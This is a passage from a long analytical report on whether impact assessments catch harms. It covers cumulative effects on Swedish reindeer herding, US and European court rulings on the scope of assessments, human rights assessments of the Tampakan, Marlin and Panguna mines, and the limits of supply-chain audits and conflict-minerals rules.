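Company control can't be the whole explanation. It would explain why a company hid a large total, but some companies must have had small totals, and reporting them would have helped their applications. None of the 23 that did extra work reported a small total. Many probably had no method for calculating the total.

**Data on other projects are missing.** One official at the workshop said that each authority has "no idea what is going on with the other projects". The authorities had no shared record of applications, so neither they nor a mining company could easily find out that a wind farm was about to apply for the same valley. Civil servants proposed a joint database, but only the herders have the information the civil servants need most, which is how each herd uses the land. Vilhelmina norra, a herding community with 61 members, estimated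 that in 2014 alone it spent about 70 working days in meetings about competing land uses and wrote 20 to 30 formal statements. If a community can't spare the time, the permit decision may go against it.

But missing data do not explain the Laver assessment, where the assessors knew about the wind farm and mentioned it.

**Nobody has authority over total disturbance.** Even a perfect calculation of cumulative effects needs someone to act on it. The officials had no agreed limit on how much disturbance one herding community should have to bear, and the law required them to prevent significant harm to herding without defining "significant". Some wanted a fixed upper limit, possibly with areas closed to development. Others complained that politicians insisted herding and industry could coexist but left individual officials to make it work. Some thought the existing rules already let them consider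 cumulative effects, though most of what participants said suggested otherwise.

In the invented district, a regulator with a limit of 25% would approve eight projects and refuse the ninth. The ninth company could reasonably complain that its project was no worse than the others and was refused only because it applied last. Dividing the 25% fairly would mean deciding in advance which projects deserve the land, and no one assessing a single mine can do that. This seems the most fundamental of the five causes. The others would be easier to fix if some authority were responsible for the total, because it would need the data and a common baseline.

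### How US law narrowed the duty

A law can require assessors to look beyond a single project, and US regulations did so for most of the time since 1978. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, stresses that the 1978 definition of cumulative impact covered other actions by anyone, so each agency had to count harms it had no power to regulate. That wording was removed in 2020, restored in 2022 and removed again in 2025.

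The 2025 repeal began in January, when President Trump revoked a 1977 executive order that had directed the Council on Environmental Quality to write binding rules. The Council then concluded that it might lack the power to bind other agencies. In its February 2025 guidance, it noted that the 1969 Act does not use the term "cumulative effects". In July 2025, seven federal departments and agencies changed their own procedures, and several replaced binding rules with guidance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The Interior Department finished its changes in February 2026 by rescinding more than 80% of its rules, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. US agencies may still study cumulative effects, but no government-wide rule requires them to.

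The Supreme Court narrowed the duty in a different way in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. It covered the railway but did not study in detail the extra drilling the line would encourage or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the Board should have studied both in detail, and struck down the approval.

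All eight justices who took part sided with the railway, but for different reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the project and leave out the effects of projects separate in time or place, even if it can foresee them. He added that courts must defer to the agency's choice so long as it is reasonable. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, reasoned more narrowly that the Board had no legal power to reject a railway because of the oil it would carry, so studying the effects of that oil could not have changed its decision.

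The Court did not rule directly on cumulative effects, and the majority's reasoning may not exclude them. The drilling and refining were separate projects that might follow from the railway. In the herding district, the question is how much pasture earlier projects have already taken. An agency could accept the ruling in full and still describe that loss, because the harm from a new project depends on how much pasture is left. But the ruling makes it much harder to force a reluctant agency to do so.

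The lower courts have mostly followed the ruling's deferential tone. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, found in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) that agencies had won more than 80% of 44 decisions that applied the ruling in its first year. Cumulative effects remained one of the agencies' weak points, and some lost because they had excluded obviously adjacent projects or skipped the cumulative analysis altogether. WilmerHale expects those losses to become rarer, because the courts were mostly judging reviews that agencies had written under the old rules. In March 2026 a federal appeals court applied the deferential standard and allowed a land exchange needed for a copper mine in Arizona to go ahead, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had filed a brief supporting that approach.

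### How European courts widened it

The UK Supreme Court had ruled the other way on a similar question a year earlier, in *Finch v Surrey County Council* (June 2024). Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, had challenged Surrey's decision to let a company expand oil production at Horse Hill. The assessors had counted the roughly 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases that the site itself would emit over the project's life, but not the roughly 10 million tonnes from burning the oil.

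The judges decided by three votes to two that the emissions from burning the oil were effects of the project, so the assessment had to include them. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, relied on both sides' agreement that the oil would inevitably be burned. It did not matter that the burning would happen elsewhere, after others had refined the oil. He distinguished oil from a material such as steel, which has so many possible uses that nobody could say much about their effects. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that national climate policy should deal with these emissions and that a local planning authority was badly placed to judge them.

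*Finch* required the council to know the figure and let the public see it before deciding, but did not oblige the council to refuse permission. Other courts soon applied the reasoning. In September 2024 the High Court in London quashed the permission for a new coal mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria, and in January 2025 a Scottish court set aside the approvals for two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw.

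Two international courts then reached similar conclusions about Norway. In May 2025 the EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, ruled that emissions from burning a field's oil and gas count as effects of the project under the EU's directive on environmental assessment. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about Norwegian licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. It accepted that Norway could leave the full climate assessment until a company applied to start production, but said that a government must quantify the emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad, before it authorises production. By that reasoning, splitting permits into stages is acceptable if someone assesses the whole effect while the project can still be refused. The Swedish concession procedure did not meet that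 condition for effects on herding.

These European rulings extend the assessment of an oil well to the places where its products end up. They do not require anyone to add that well's emissions to those of all the others, although each well's emissions matter mainly as part of a global total. The EU directive separately requires assessors to consider a project's effects together with those of other existing or approved projects. The assessment of the ninth project in the invented district would therefore have to count the first eight if the regulator had already approved them. If all twelve companies applied in the same month, each assessor could properly leave out the other eleven projects, because none of them would be existing or approved.

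The directive's requirement on cumulative effects already applied in Sweden when companies wrote most of the 56 assessments. But Swedish law had turned it into few clear obligations, and the assessors never produced a total for the 23 most careful applications. A wider legal duty helps only if it gives the people who write the assessments requirements that they can't satisfy with two sentences.

### The case for a narrow scope

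Mining companies object to wide assessments mainly because they cause delay. The National Mining Association's *Supreme Court Limits Expansive NEPA Reviews* (2025) gives the example of a Montana coal mine whose 2015 permit was sent back for broader review three times. The Utah railway was approved in December 2021 but still had no track under construction when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. Justice Kavanaugh added that agencies write ever longer statements because they are afraid of losing in court. The railway's statement ran to 3,600 pages for 88 miles of track, which does suggest a problem, because readers can miss harms in a document that long.

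A second objection is that wide assessments are speculative. To assess the drilling that the railway would encourage, the Board would have had to guess how many wells companies would drill and where, which depends on the oil price and other people's decisions. A guess that is too high may stop a useful project, and one that is too low may give false comfort. It is also unclear who should answer for the harm. A railway board can't regulate oil wells, so it seems odd to hold up its decision over them.

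The delay argument rests mostly on individual cases chosen by people who want shorter reviews, and these cases do not show how much time cumulative analysis adds on average. Some of that time goes to redoing work that was done badly. In the invented district, the twelve assessors would each need the same map of the pasture, so one shared study, such as a regional assessment, might save time overall.

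The argument that cumulative effects are too speculative to assess is much stronger for future projects than for existing ones. The locations of operating mines and permitted wind farms are already known. In *Finch*, the oil was certain to be burned, and estimating the emissions took little more than multiplying the amount of oil by a standard factor. An assessment could include every loss that is certain or already approved and describe the rest as possibilities, without predicting how many oil wells will exist in 2050.

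The argument about control is harder to answer, and much of the disagreement is about it. Justice Sotomayor thinks an agency should study what it can act on. That seems right for the railway board, but it would not excuse the authority in the herding district, which could refuse a mine because the herd has no pasture to spare. Paterson objects to the majority's wider reasoning because it lets agencies divide up a harm according to who regulates what. He gives the example of the State Department's 2014 statement on the Keystone XL pipeline, which considered the pipeline's emissions together with those of another pipeline. The new ruling would have made that analysis optional. If one agency regulates mines, another wind farms and a third forestry, each can properly ignore the other two, and no assessment includes the herd's total loss. Elected politicians might have acted on that total even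 if no single agency could.

Defenders of the ruling can reply that agencies may still do the wider analysis if they think it useful. The closest available evidence on what happens when adding up the cumulative effects is optional comes from the Swedish companies that did extra work, though they are not agencies. These companies had met the herders and written a separate section about them, and most had noted the other projects nearby, but none gave a figure for the combined loss.

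## Do human rights assessments of mines catch harms that take decades?

The Swedish assessors' work ended when the government decided on the permit. A company, its investors or a charity can commission a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) at any stage, from before a mine opens to long after it has closed. Later assessments should be better at catching delayed harms, because assessors can measure what earlier ones had to guess, but by then the damage may be beyond repair. Assessors studied the Tampakan, Marlin and Panguna mines at different stages, and what they could find depended heavily on the timing.

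### Before mining: Tampakan

Tampakan is a large copper and gold deposit in the mountains of Mindanao, in the southern Philippines. In 2013 Brigitte Hamm and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany published a human rights assessment of a proposed open-pit mine there. Church aid organisations commissioned the study, so neither the company nor the government controlled it. The mine would have displaced about 5,000 people, most of them B'laan, an Indigenous people.

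Hamm and colleagues found that the mining project was harming people before excavation began. Soldiers and militia were operating around the site, there had been killings, and it was doubtful that the B'laan had freely consented to the mine. An environmental assessor who recorded harms only from the start of excavation would have missed all of this.

Effects expected after closure were harder to assess. Human rights researchers have no method of their own for forecasting the chemistry of waste rock, so they depend on engineers' forecasts, like those that proved unreliable at the American mines. The long-range forecasts for Tampakan also remain untested. The mining group Glencore took over Xstrata, the project's controlling owner, in 2013 and sold its stake in the project two years later without building the mine. The assessment had little to do with the delay, because the province had banned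 open-pit mining in 2010.

### During mining: Marlin

On Common Ground Consultants' *Human Rights Assessment of Goldcorp's Marlin Mine* (2010) was published when the Guatemalan gold mine had been producing for about five years. A group of investors that included two Swedish national pension funds had heard allegations of abuses, visited the mine in 2008 and asked its owner, Goldcorp, to commission an independent study. Goldcorp agreed and paid for it. A committee made up of a Guatemalan from outside government, an investor representative and a company representative chose the consultants and set the scope.

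The consultants planned a study in which local people would help to identify the harms. Seven months after the launch, they told the committee that this was not feasible because important groups were taking little part. They relied instead on company policies, existing data, expert opinion and whatever testimony they could get, and changed their stated aim to reviewing the mine's "potential impact". The committee also dropped the planned peer review. The consultants called their findings on impacts partial and said that the people and authorities of Sipacapa, one of the two municipalities around the mine, were not adequately represented.

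Their frankness about this gap makes the rest of the document easier to trust, but the gap is serious. People who believe a mine has harmed them have good reason to avoid a study its owner is paying for, so the people harmed most may be the hardest to reach.

The consultants advised Goldcorp to stop buying land and expanding the mine until the Guatemalan state had properly consulted the communities. In the same month, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend mining at Marlin. The government did not do so, the Commission dropped the request in 2011, and the mine ran until 2017. The consultants also reviewed water, health and the plans for closure, but closure was still seven years away and nobody could yet observe how the waste would behave afterward.

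### What published assessments leave out

Marlin was an early example, and later assessors might have learned from it. *Bridging the Gap Between HRIA and Real Impact* (Christopher, 2026) checked published human rights assessments of mines from 2012 to 2025 against the four steps of human rights due diligence. Mercy Christopher works for Synergy Global Consulting, which carries out such assessments, and she presented her findings at an impact assessment conference.

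Most of the assessors covered both actual and potential harms, but they tended to blur the two with phrases such as "could cause" or "may contribute". For delayed harms, this hides the most important fact, which is whether people have already been harmed. "The mine may contribute to lung disease" could describe a village where people are already ill, or one where people are breathing dust now and may fall ill in 2045. A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the village needs a clinic or less dust. The consultants at Marlin at least had a reason for the vaguer wording, because they lacked the testimony to confirm what had happened.

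The recommendations were often generic, such as "update plan" or "engage", and the assessors rarely said who should carry them out. Any harm can go unaddressed as a result, but one due in thirty years is especially likely to, because the people who read the recommendation will probably have left the company by then. The assessors also paid little attention to whether anyone was checking that existing measures worked. Christopher found little public evidence of how companies had responded. Assessors who spoke directly to rightsholders, and not only to their representatives, gave a fuller account of which activities harmed whom.

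Christopher's conclusions fit the evidence from environmental assessments, but they rest on a conference presentation. She does not say how many assessments she read or which ones, and she gives no counts, so "tend to" could mean 60% of them or 95%. She looked only at published documents, so she may have missed fixes that companies did not announce, and confidential assessments could be better or worse. Her criticism of her own field is credible, though as a consultant she also has an interest in showing that clients need better assessments.

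Her examples are assessments made before approval, during exploration or during operation. None was made after a mine had closed, when many of the slowest harms appear.

### After closure: Panguna

The Panguna copper and gold mine is on Bougainville, an autonomous island region of Papua New Guinea. Bougainville Copper Limited (BCL), majority-owned by the company now called Rio Tinto, ran it from 1972 to 1989 and released about a billion tonnes of waste into the rivers below. Anger over the damage and the division of the profits led to an uprising that stopped the mining, and then to a civil war that lasted until 1998 and killed up to 15,000 people. The mine was never formally closed. In 2016, Rio Tinto handed its shares to the governments of Bougainville and Papua New Guinea.

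Adams and Kerwin (2020), in *After the mine*, reported on conditions there for the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity. Their team visited 38 villages and interviewed 60 people, who described polluted rivers, buried gardens, skin diseases and children drowning at river crossings. Later that year 156 residents, with the centre's help, complained to the Australian National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about Australian companies under international guidelines. According to the office's *Update Statement* (2026), the residents asked Rio Tinto to take part in a customary reconciliation, pay for an independent assessment and contribute to a fund for repairing the damage.

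Rio Tinto agreed in 2021 to fund the first comprehensive assessment of the mine's effects. An environmental firm, Tetra Tech Coffey, did the work under a committee of community leaders, governments, companies and the complainants' lawyers, with an independent chair. The results of the first phase came out in December 2024, 35 years after mining stopped.

The Human Rights Law Centre's *Landmark investigation into former Rio Tinto Panguna mine confirms major environmental damage* reports the assessors' conclusion that the river system would not return naturally to its earlier state for at least 100 years. The waste was still moving, and since 1989 tailings had spread over new land, including a wetland that had entirely lost its value for gathering palm leaves, hunting and fishing. Two sections of an old levee might also collapse, one affecting about 50 households and the other about 30.

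The centre represents the complainants and chose the quotations, but it included some reassuring ones. Samples of community drinking water showed no health risk from the mine's chemicals or metals, except for water from the pit and the main river. The assessors judged food grown in the area to be low risk, though they wanted more work on metals in some soil and food. These results do not contradict the residents, many of whom bathe in the river and wade across it, but they suggest that floods and failing levees are a more immediate danger than contaminated wells.

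Because the assessors arrived late, they could measure effects that nobody could have measured in 1970, but the terms of their study excluded others. They covered the mine's effects since 1989, which left out the 17 years when it was operating. They examined social harms only where these followed directly from environmental ones, which left out the division of the profits, of which local landowners had received 1.4%. Because no one had done a comprehensive study before, the first phase concentrated on the areas of greatest present risk, according to a summary from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. That order was sensible, but it postponed the study of possible health effects to a later phase, as RNZ's *Panguna mine legacy assessment reveals ongoing devastation* (2024) reported, so any slow disease among the more than 25,000 people living around and downstream of the mine remained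 unmeasured.

### What Rio Tinto has accepted, promised and paid

On the day the results came out, Rio Tinto (2024) said it recognised the gravity of the impacts and accepted the findings, but it has not accepted legal liability. In May 2024 a separate group had begun a class action against Rio Tinto and BCL in Papua New Guinea, funded by an outside investor who would share any award. A judge dismissed the case in September 2025 as an abuse of process. The plaintiffs have appealed, and Rio Tinto is still contesting the case. The Australian National Contact Point has made no finding on whether the company's past conduct met the guidelines.

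The largest promise came nearly two years after the assessment. On 16 November 2026, Rio Tinto said it would put $250 million "over the coming years" into a fund to address the mine's environmental and human rights impacts, according to Mining Engineering's *Rio Tinto to contribute $250 million to fund addressing Bougainville mine legacy* (2026). It will set up the fund with Bougainville's government and BCL. The sum is about $10,000 for each person living around and downstream of the mine, or 25 cents for each tonne of waste in the rivers. It is hard to say whether that is enough. Rio Tinto says some of the damage needs further investigation before anyone can design a long-term response, so the figure can't be the price of a finished clean-up plan.

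So far, the company has funded more modest work. It paid for most of the assessment, with BCL covering the rest, and is also supporting a water and sanitation programme, which had installed 56 rainwater systems, four boreholes and two gravity-fed supplies by the end of June 2026. In March 2026, BCL reported that it had demolished three unsafe walls and that work was under way to remove hazardous chemicals from the old port and to reduce flooding at one creek.

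Community leaders had complained that this was too slow. Some of the urgent dangers had been on record since August 2022, when the consultants published a preliminary study (Torre 2025, *Rio Tinto urged to accelerate action on remediation of Panguna mine disaster*). The Human Rights Law Centre's *Early environmental report on Rio Tinto's former Panguna mine highlights clear risks* says the consultants warned in that study that a levee was almost certain to collapse, but could not predict when. Rio Tinto (2026) replied to such criticism that any response needed consultation, careful planning and a staged approach. The company also had trouble getting access to the site, according to *Rio Tinto's abandoned Panguna copper mine still a threat, report says*, and in April 2026 a cyclone severely disrupted access to food, water and health services near the mine.

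The Panguna assessment meets more of the criteria for catching a harm than most of the others. The assessors named the harms and measured some of them, and the company has changed what it does. But the damage had already happened, and the assessment began only because residents had complained.

### Why decades defeat assessors

Waste rock can react with air and water for decades. At Panguna, the amount of copper seeping from the waste rock dump has fallen by about 90% since 1989, yet the dump is still the river's main source of acid, copper and cadmium. An assessor in 2000 would have seen rapid improvement and might have forecast that the problem would soon be over. Early errors in classifying waste rock can also persist for years, and correcting them after the rock is dumped does not remove the acid. The Environmental Defenders Office, an Australian legal centre, describes a mine whose independent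 monitor warned in the first monitoring report that the company had misclassified acid-forming waste rock as harmless. The same risk appeared in every later report.

Some mining diseases can appear years after a worker has left the mine. One is silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs caused by breathing fine silica dust, and South African gold mining has unusually good data on the delay. Eva Hnizdo and Gerhard Sluis-Cremer (1993) followed 2,235 white gold miners until 1991, using chest X-rays, and found that 313 had developed the disease. In 57% of those cases, the signs appeared only after the man had left mining, on average more than seven years later. An assessor who X-rayed only the current workforce would have missed more than half of the eventual cases, even with perfect equipment. The results don't necessarily apply to black miners, who did most of the dustiest work. They often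 went home to rural areas where few doctors could diagnose them, so the full toll was probably even harder to detect.

However, the silicosis study also shows that a long delay does not always prevent a forecast. The risk rose steeply with the total amount of dust a man had breathed, so an assessor who had measured the dust could have estimated the number of future cases. The delay does mean that an assessor cannot wait to see whether anyone falls ill, and it is a greater obstacle where nobody yet knows how much disease a given exposure causes.

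A mine's owner can leave before the harm appears, and a good forecast doesn't solve that problem. Human rights due diligence assumes that a company will stay to act on its findings and track the results. Rio Tinto gave up its shares in Panguna 27 years after production stopped, when the waste was still spreading. Goldcorp, which had promised to respond to the Marlin assessment, became part of the mining company Newmont in 2019. At Kabwe in Zambia, where lead from an old mine still pollutes the town, campaigners want Anglo American to answer for its historical role. Gcwabe (2026), in *Rio Tinto's $250 million Bougainville commitment raises questions for Anglo American*, urged the company to follow Rio Tinto's example. Anglo American has contested its responsibility in court. Some governments require companies to deposit clean-up money in advance, through a closure bond, which is meant to remain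 available after the owner leaves.

The people who commission a study also decide how far ahead it looks. Most of the assessments that Singh and colleagues examined for mines at risk of acid drainage ended within four years of the planned closure, but a tailings dam has to hold for as long as there are tailings behind it. In a follow-up to a complaint about a different company, the Australian National Contact Point (2025) said that the company's consultation should cover the dam's full lifetime. A short study period is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because the commissioners only have to give the consultants a different instruction. A longer forecast would be less certain, but ending the study at closure amounts to assuming that no harm occurs afterward.

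### Is Panguna too old to count?

Panguna can't show that a modern advance assessment would have missed the harm, because nobody made one. The company and the Australian colonial administration signed the mining agreement in 1967, two years before the US Congress passed the first environmental assessment law. No law required BCL to assess the mine's environmental impact, and according to Adams and Kerwin it did not. The UN endorsed its Guiding Principles in 2011, 22 years after mining stopped.

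The objection is correct about the 1960s. A modern assessor would almost certainly have noticed that a billion tonnes of waste would bury a river valley, and might have got the design changed. But both sides had named the main physical harms before production began. A 1971 agreement required the company to keep flooding and tailings damage within its lease, and to take practicable measures to limit copper in the tailings. The landowners had opposed the mine from the start. The main problem was less ignorance than the lack of anyone with both the power and the will to hold the company to its undertakings, which an assessment does not provide by itself.

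A modern assessor would also have struggled to predict what happened after 1989. Forecasts of a mine's aftermath assume that someone will close it properly and maintain its levees, but at Panguna a war prevented both. Given the protests, an assessor could have warned of unrest, but could hardly have predicted that the site would go 35 years without maintenance.

The objection also does not apply after 2011, when the UN endorsed the principles, which call on companies to look for the harms they have caused. Rio Tinto remained the majority owner for another five years, but the first comprehensive assessment began only after it had given up its stake and residents had complained. The danger and difficulty of working at the site may explain some of the delay.

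Only old mines have decades of aftermath to study. If a company assessed a new mine in 2012, fully following the UN's principles, and the mine closed in 2035, nobody could compare the forecast with a harm that emerged forty years after closure until 2075. Excluding old mines would leave Tampakan, where there was no mine to observe, and Marlin, which closed only in 2017. There is therefore little evidence on whether modern human rights assessments catch very slow harms.

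Panguna may provide a newer test. Bougainville's government wants to reopen the mine, and its president said after an attack on a camp there that he would press ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Attack hits Panguna camp as Bougainville backs copper mine restart* (2026). Assessors of a new mine would have detailed measurements that nobody had in 1967, but a baseline taken from those measurements would already include the first mine's damage.

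## Does supply-chain due diligence find harms that no single buyer causes?

A mine usually has one operator, so assessors know whose conduct to study. A garment factory may sew for a dozen brands, each of which takes a small share of its output and checks on it separately. If the manager locks the fire exits, any one of the brands can discover this and insist on a change. But the workers may also be sewing 70 hours a week because all twelve brands want their orders sooner and for less money, and each brand could honestly report that its own order needed only a few extra hours.

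### How a buyer checks its suppliers

A buyer's due diligence usually starts with a risk map that ranks countries, materials and suppliers by how serious and how likely harm is. The buyer then asks its suppliers to sign a code of conduct on matters such as wages, safety and union rights. It checks compliance with questionnaires and social audits, which are private inspections of working conditions. Auditors typically spend a few days or less at a factory, where they look round the building, read the pay and time records and talk to some of the workers. The supplier then promises to fix any faults under a corrective action plan. The buyer's main threat is to stop ordering from suppliers with many violations, according to Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review of a book by the labour scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla.

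*Mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence in practice*, by two advisers on the subject, da Graça Pires and Schönfelder, describes how many French and German companies rely on the cheapest of these steps. These companies send every direct supplier the same questionnaire, so a banana grower and a T-shirt factory both have to say whether they have a child labour policy. Their codes of conduct often make the supplier guarantee that there are no human rights risks in its business, or even in its supply chain. No supplier can honestly promise that, and one that has signed has good reason to hide its problems.

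Harrison (2023), in *Human Rights Due Diligence*, interviewed some of the consultants who do more thorough work and found that leading practitioners disagreed about important parts of the method. The consultants also compete on price and speed, which Harrison thinks risks a race to the bottom.

### What auditors find and what they miss

Auditors reported few cases of child labour, forced labour, discrimination, harassment or interference with unions in a collection of 21,041 inspections across several industries between 2011 and 2017, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). The low count might mean that the factories were good, but checking that requires asking the workers separately, as the auditing firm ELEVATE did in Bangladesh and India. Mark Anner, a labour scholar, similarly compared the violations found by inspectors for the Fair Labor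 Association, an American monitoring body, with the complaints that workers or their representatives had made.

| | Auditors | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment in Bangladesh | 0.18% | 30% |
| Harassment in India | 0.8% | 28% |
| Violations of union rights, as a share of all those reported | 5% | About 33% |

The harassment figures measure slightly different things. The workers' figures are shares of people, some of whom may have seen the same incident, while the auditors' figure for India is a share of audits. But the auditors also counted verbal and physical abuse, and they included any audit that found at least one case, both of which should have raised their figure. The comparison on union rights is weaker, because people who complain are not a random sample of workers, and a union is more likely than a lone employee to file a complaint.

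Auditors are best at finding problems they can see or read, such as a blocked exit, which takes a few minutes to spot. Of the violations that the Fair Labor Association found, 40% concerned health and safety and 31% concerned pay, benefits or working hours. But auditors had inspected factories at Ali Enterprises in Pakistan and Rana Plaza in Bangladesh before the 2012 fire at the first and the 2013 collapse of the second killed hundreds of people. An auditor needs to know about buildings to recognize a weak column. Safety in Bangladesh's large export factories has improved since then, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024), partly because many brands signed a binding safety accord with unions.

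Factories also hide problems from auditors. *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports that at almost every site Transparentem examined in India and Myanmar, workers said managers had hidden adolescent employees or told them to stay home during audits. Kuruvilla found that audits in some countries were unreliable more than half the time, and in China an industry of coaches helps factories pass them.

Payment arrangements make this worse. A study of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. Some of those suppliers may have paid because they had little to hide, but auditors also told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings. Audits are also short. One expert described an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, perhaps thirty times the effort of an ordinary audit, and uncovered several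 thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Buyers seldom order such investigations unless a scandal has already reached the newspapers.

More audits do not seem to solve the problem. *The Audit Charade*, a report by the German women's rights group FEMNET, presents the results of interviews that the Bangladesh Institute for Labour Studies held with 384 workers from 25 factories near Dhaka. All the factories held several certificates, and auditors visited them eight or nine times a month but rarely assessed the effects of production outside the gates. Almost two-thirds of the workers said their factory released its liquid waste into drains, canals or a river. A government inspector described one factory that used 250,000 litres of water a day but could treat only 150,000. Separate sampling near the textile factories found raised levels of lead in the soil, and of PFAS, a group of long-lasting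 industrial chemicals, at 500 to 700 times the American limits for drinking water.

The study included no uncertified factories for comparison, so it could not show whether conditions there were worse. But an auditor who checks one factory's treatment plant cannot measure the cumulative harm from pollution across a whole industrial district.

### Prices and deadlines

The buyers themselves can also cause a harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory sells equal amounts to six brands and earns $100 for every $98 it spends. Each brand then demands a 3% discount. One discount costs the factory 50 cents, so it could grant four and still break even. All six leave it with $97 of income against $98 of costs. The manager can do little about the price of cloth or electricity, so the savings come from the workers, through higher hourly quotas, unpaid overtime or lower pay. Each brand can truthfully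 say that the factory could have afforded its discount. If one brand goes back to the old price, the factory still loses 50 cents.

Real buyers do press for discounts, though it is hard to say how many go this far. In 2016 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, sent a survey on buyers' practices to 41,387 suppliers, and 1,454 (3.5%) replied. According to Human Rights Watch, 52% of the clothing suppliers that replied said brands paid less than the cost of production. Suppliers with a grievance had more reason to reply. A factory also can't sell every order at a loss for long, so many of the replies probably refer to only some orders.

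Studies of individual countries show more clearly how the pressure reaches workers. Indian clothing suppliers that faced falling prices and shorter deadlines in 2017 and 2018 raised hourly quotas, used more overtime and held wages below what workers needed to live on, according to *Predatory Purchasing Practices in Global Supply Chains and the Employment Relations Squeeze* (2019), Harvard D3's summary of Anner's study. Anner's *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains* (2019) describes the same pressures on prices and deadlines in Bangladesh. In the Ethical Trading Initiative's *Purchasing practices in context*, a supplier in the Indian town of Tiruppur says that when a buyer approves a design late, "we have only one option—to push workers for night shifts".

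*Purchasing practices and factory level noncompliances* (2023), a review of the research, found that buyers' practices mostly affect working hours, contracts and pay. It found some evidence of an effect on safety and very little on child labour, forced labour or discrimination. The lack of evidence could mean that prices have little to do with those abuses, or that few researchers have looked.

An audit can detect the result of this pressure without changing the cause. An auditor who sees honest time sheets will record the overtime, and the corrective plan will require the manager to reduce it. But the brands' deadlines stay the same, so the manager must either turn down orders or keep a second set of time sheets for the next audit. In the 25 heavily audited factories near Dhaka, 89% of the workers said they regularly worked more than ten hours a day. A larger survey of about 1,600 workers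 in 54 factories, including those 25, found that 31% regularly worked more than 60 hours a week. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since ten hours a day for six days makes 60, but even the lower one is high for factories inspected so often.

Buyers could reward factories that have good labour standards with more orders, but the one detailed study of this found that a buyer did not. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, matched audit records with purchase orders at a clothing and equipment retailer known for taking labour standards seriously. The retailer persuaded some factories to improve and dropped some of the worst. Yet its orders did not rise when a factory's standards improved, and if anything they rose when standards fell. One possible reason is that larger orders caused the decline, because factories with more to produce by a deadline break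 their own overtime limits. The retailer's good reputation makes it atypical, but most others would probably do worse.

The UN's principles do cover these harms, because a buyer like this counts as contributing to them. But to detect them, the brand has to examine its own purchasing department, and Kuruvilla found that compliance staff usually have little influence there.

### Conflict minerals: when many buyers leave at once

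In the largest test of due diligence, more than a thousand companies began asking about the same mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo at about the same time. In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which told the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to make companies report on tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Armed groups in Congo were selling or taxing these minerals, and Congress wanted to promote peace by cutting off their money.

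The SEC issued its final rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. A company whose products need any of the four minerals must make a reasonable inquiry into the country they came from. In certain circumstances, it must then try to trace their source and everyone who handled them. It does not have to stop buying them. A company that finds it has helped pay for the fighting faces no sanction and only has to report it (Kavanagh, *US conflict minerals law not reducing war in Congo, GAO says*).

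The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared violence in the region with violence in similar countries that the rule did not cover. In *Conflict Minerals* (2024), it found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo and concluded that the rule had probably had no effect in neighbouring countries. It also linked the rule to the spread of violence around some small gold mines. Gold is easier to smuggle than the other three minerals, so armed groups may have moved to gold when the others became harder to sell.

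A 2023 study found worse effects. According to Cooley PubCo's (2024) summary of GAO's review, the study estimated that the act roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo up to 2016 and cut the number of workers at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines by 42 to 51%. Most of these miners dig by hand and live on what they sell, so losing the work means losing that income, though some may have switched to mining gold.

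In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the regulated mines with deaths elsewhere, before and after the act. They estimated that the probability of an infant dying near the mines had risen by at least 143%, and found some evidence that mothers were buying less health care. The exact size of the estimate is doubtful because it comes from household surveys in a region at war, but a fall in family income would explain an increase in infant deaths.

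The probable cause is that many buyers found it easier to leave eastern Congo than to investigate it. One electronics company switching to tantalum from another country would hardly have affected any Congolese miner, but when many companies switched, miners lost much of their market. The Congolese president also suspended mining in the east from September 2010 to March 2011, soon after Congress passed the act, and researchers can't fully separate the effects of his ban from those of the companies' withdrawal.

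Nobody had estimated these effects in advance. The SEC calculated that companies would initially spend $3 billion to $4 billion on compliance, but it did not estimate the benefits for Congolese people or the income that miners might lose. Some commenters on the draft rule had warned of a de facto embargo. A company could follow the rule perfectly and still miss the harm, because it was looking for armed groups in its own supply chain and the harm came from all the companies' combined decisions.

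Experts told GAO that the war has many deep causes and that they would not have expected disclosure alone to reduce it by much. They also said the rule had encouraged responsible sourcing and made companies aware that their purchases could affect people near the mines. But ten years after the first reports, many companies still cannot say where their minerals come from.

### What companies publish in France, Germany and Norway

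Three European countries have made a broader kind of due diligence compulsory. France's 2017 Duty of Vigilance Law applies to French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, about 280 companies. Each must publish a vigilance plan with a risk map, procedures for assessing subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent serious harm, a channel for complaints and a system for monitoring results. Germany's 2021 law now covers companies with more than 1,000 employees there. Norway's Transparency Act, also from 2021, requires companies to publish an account of their due diligence and answer questions from the public.

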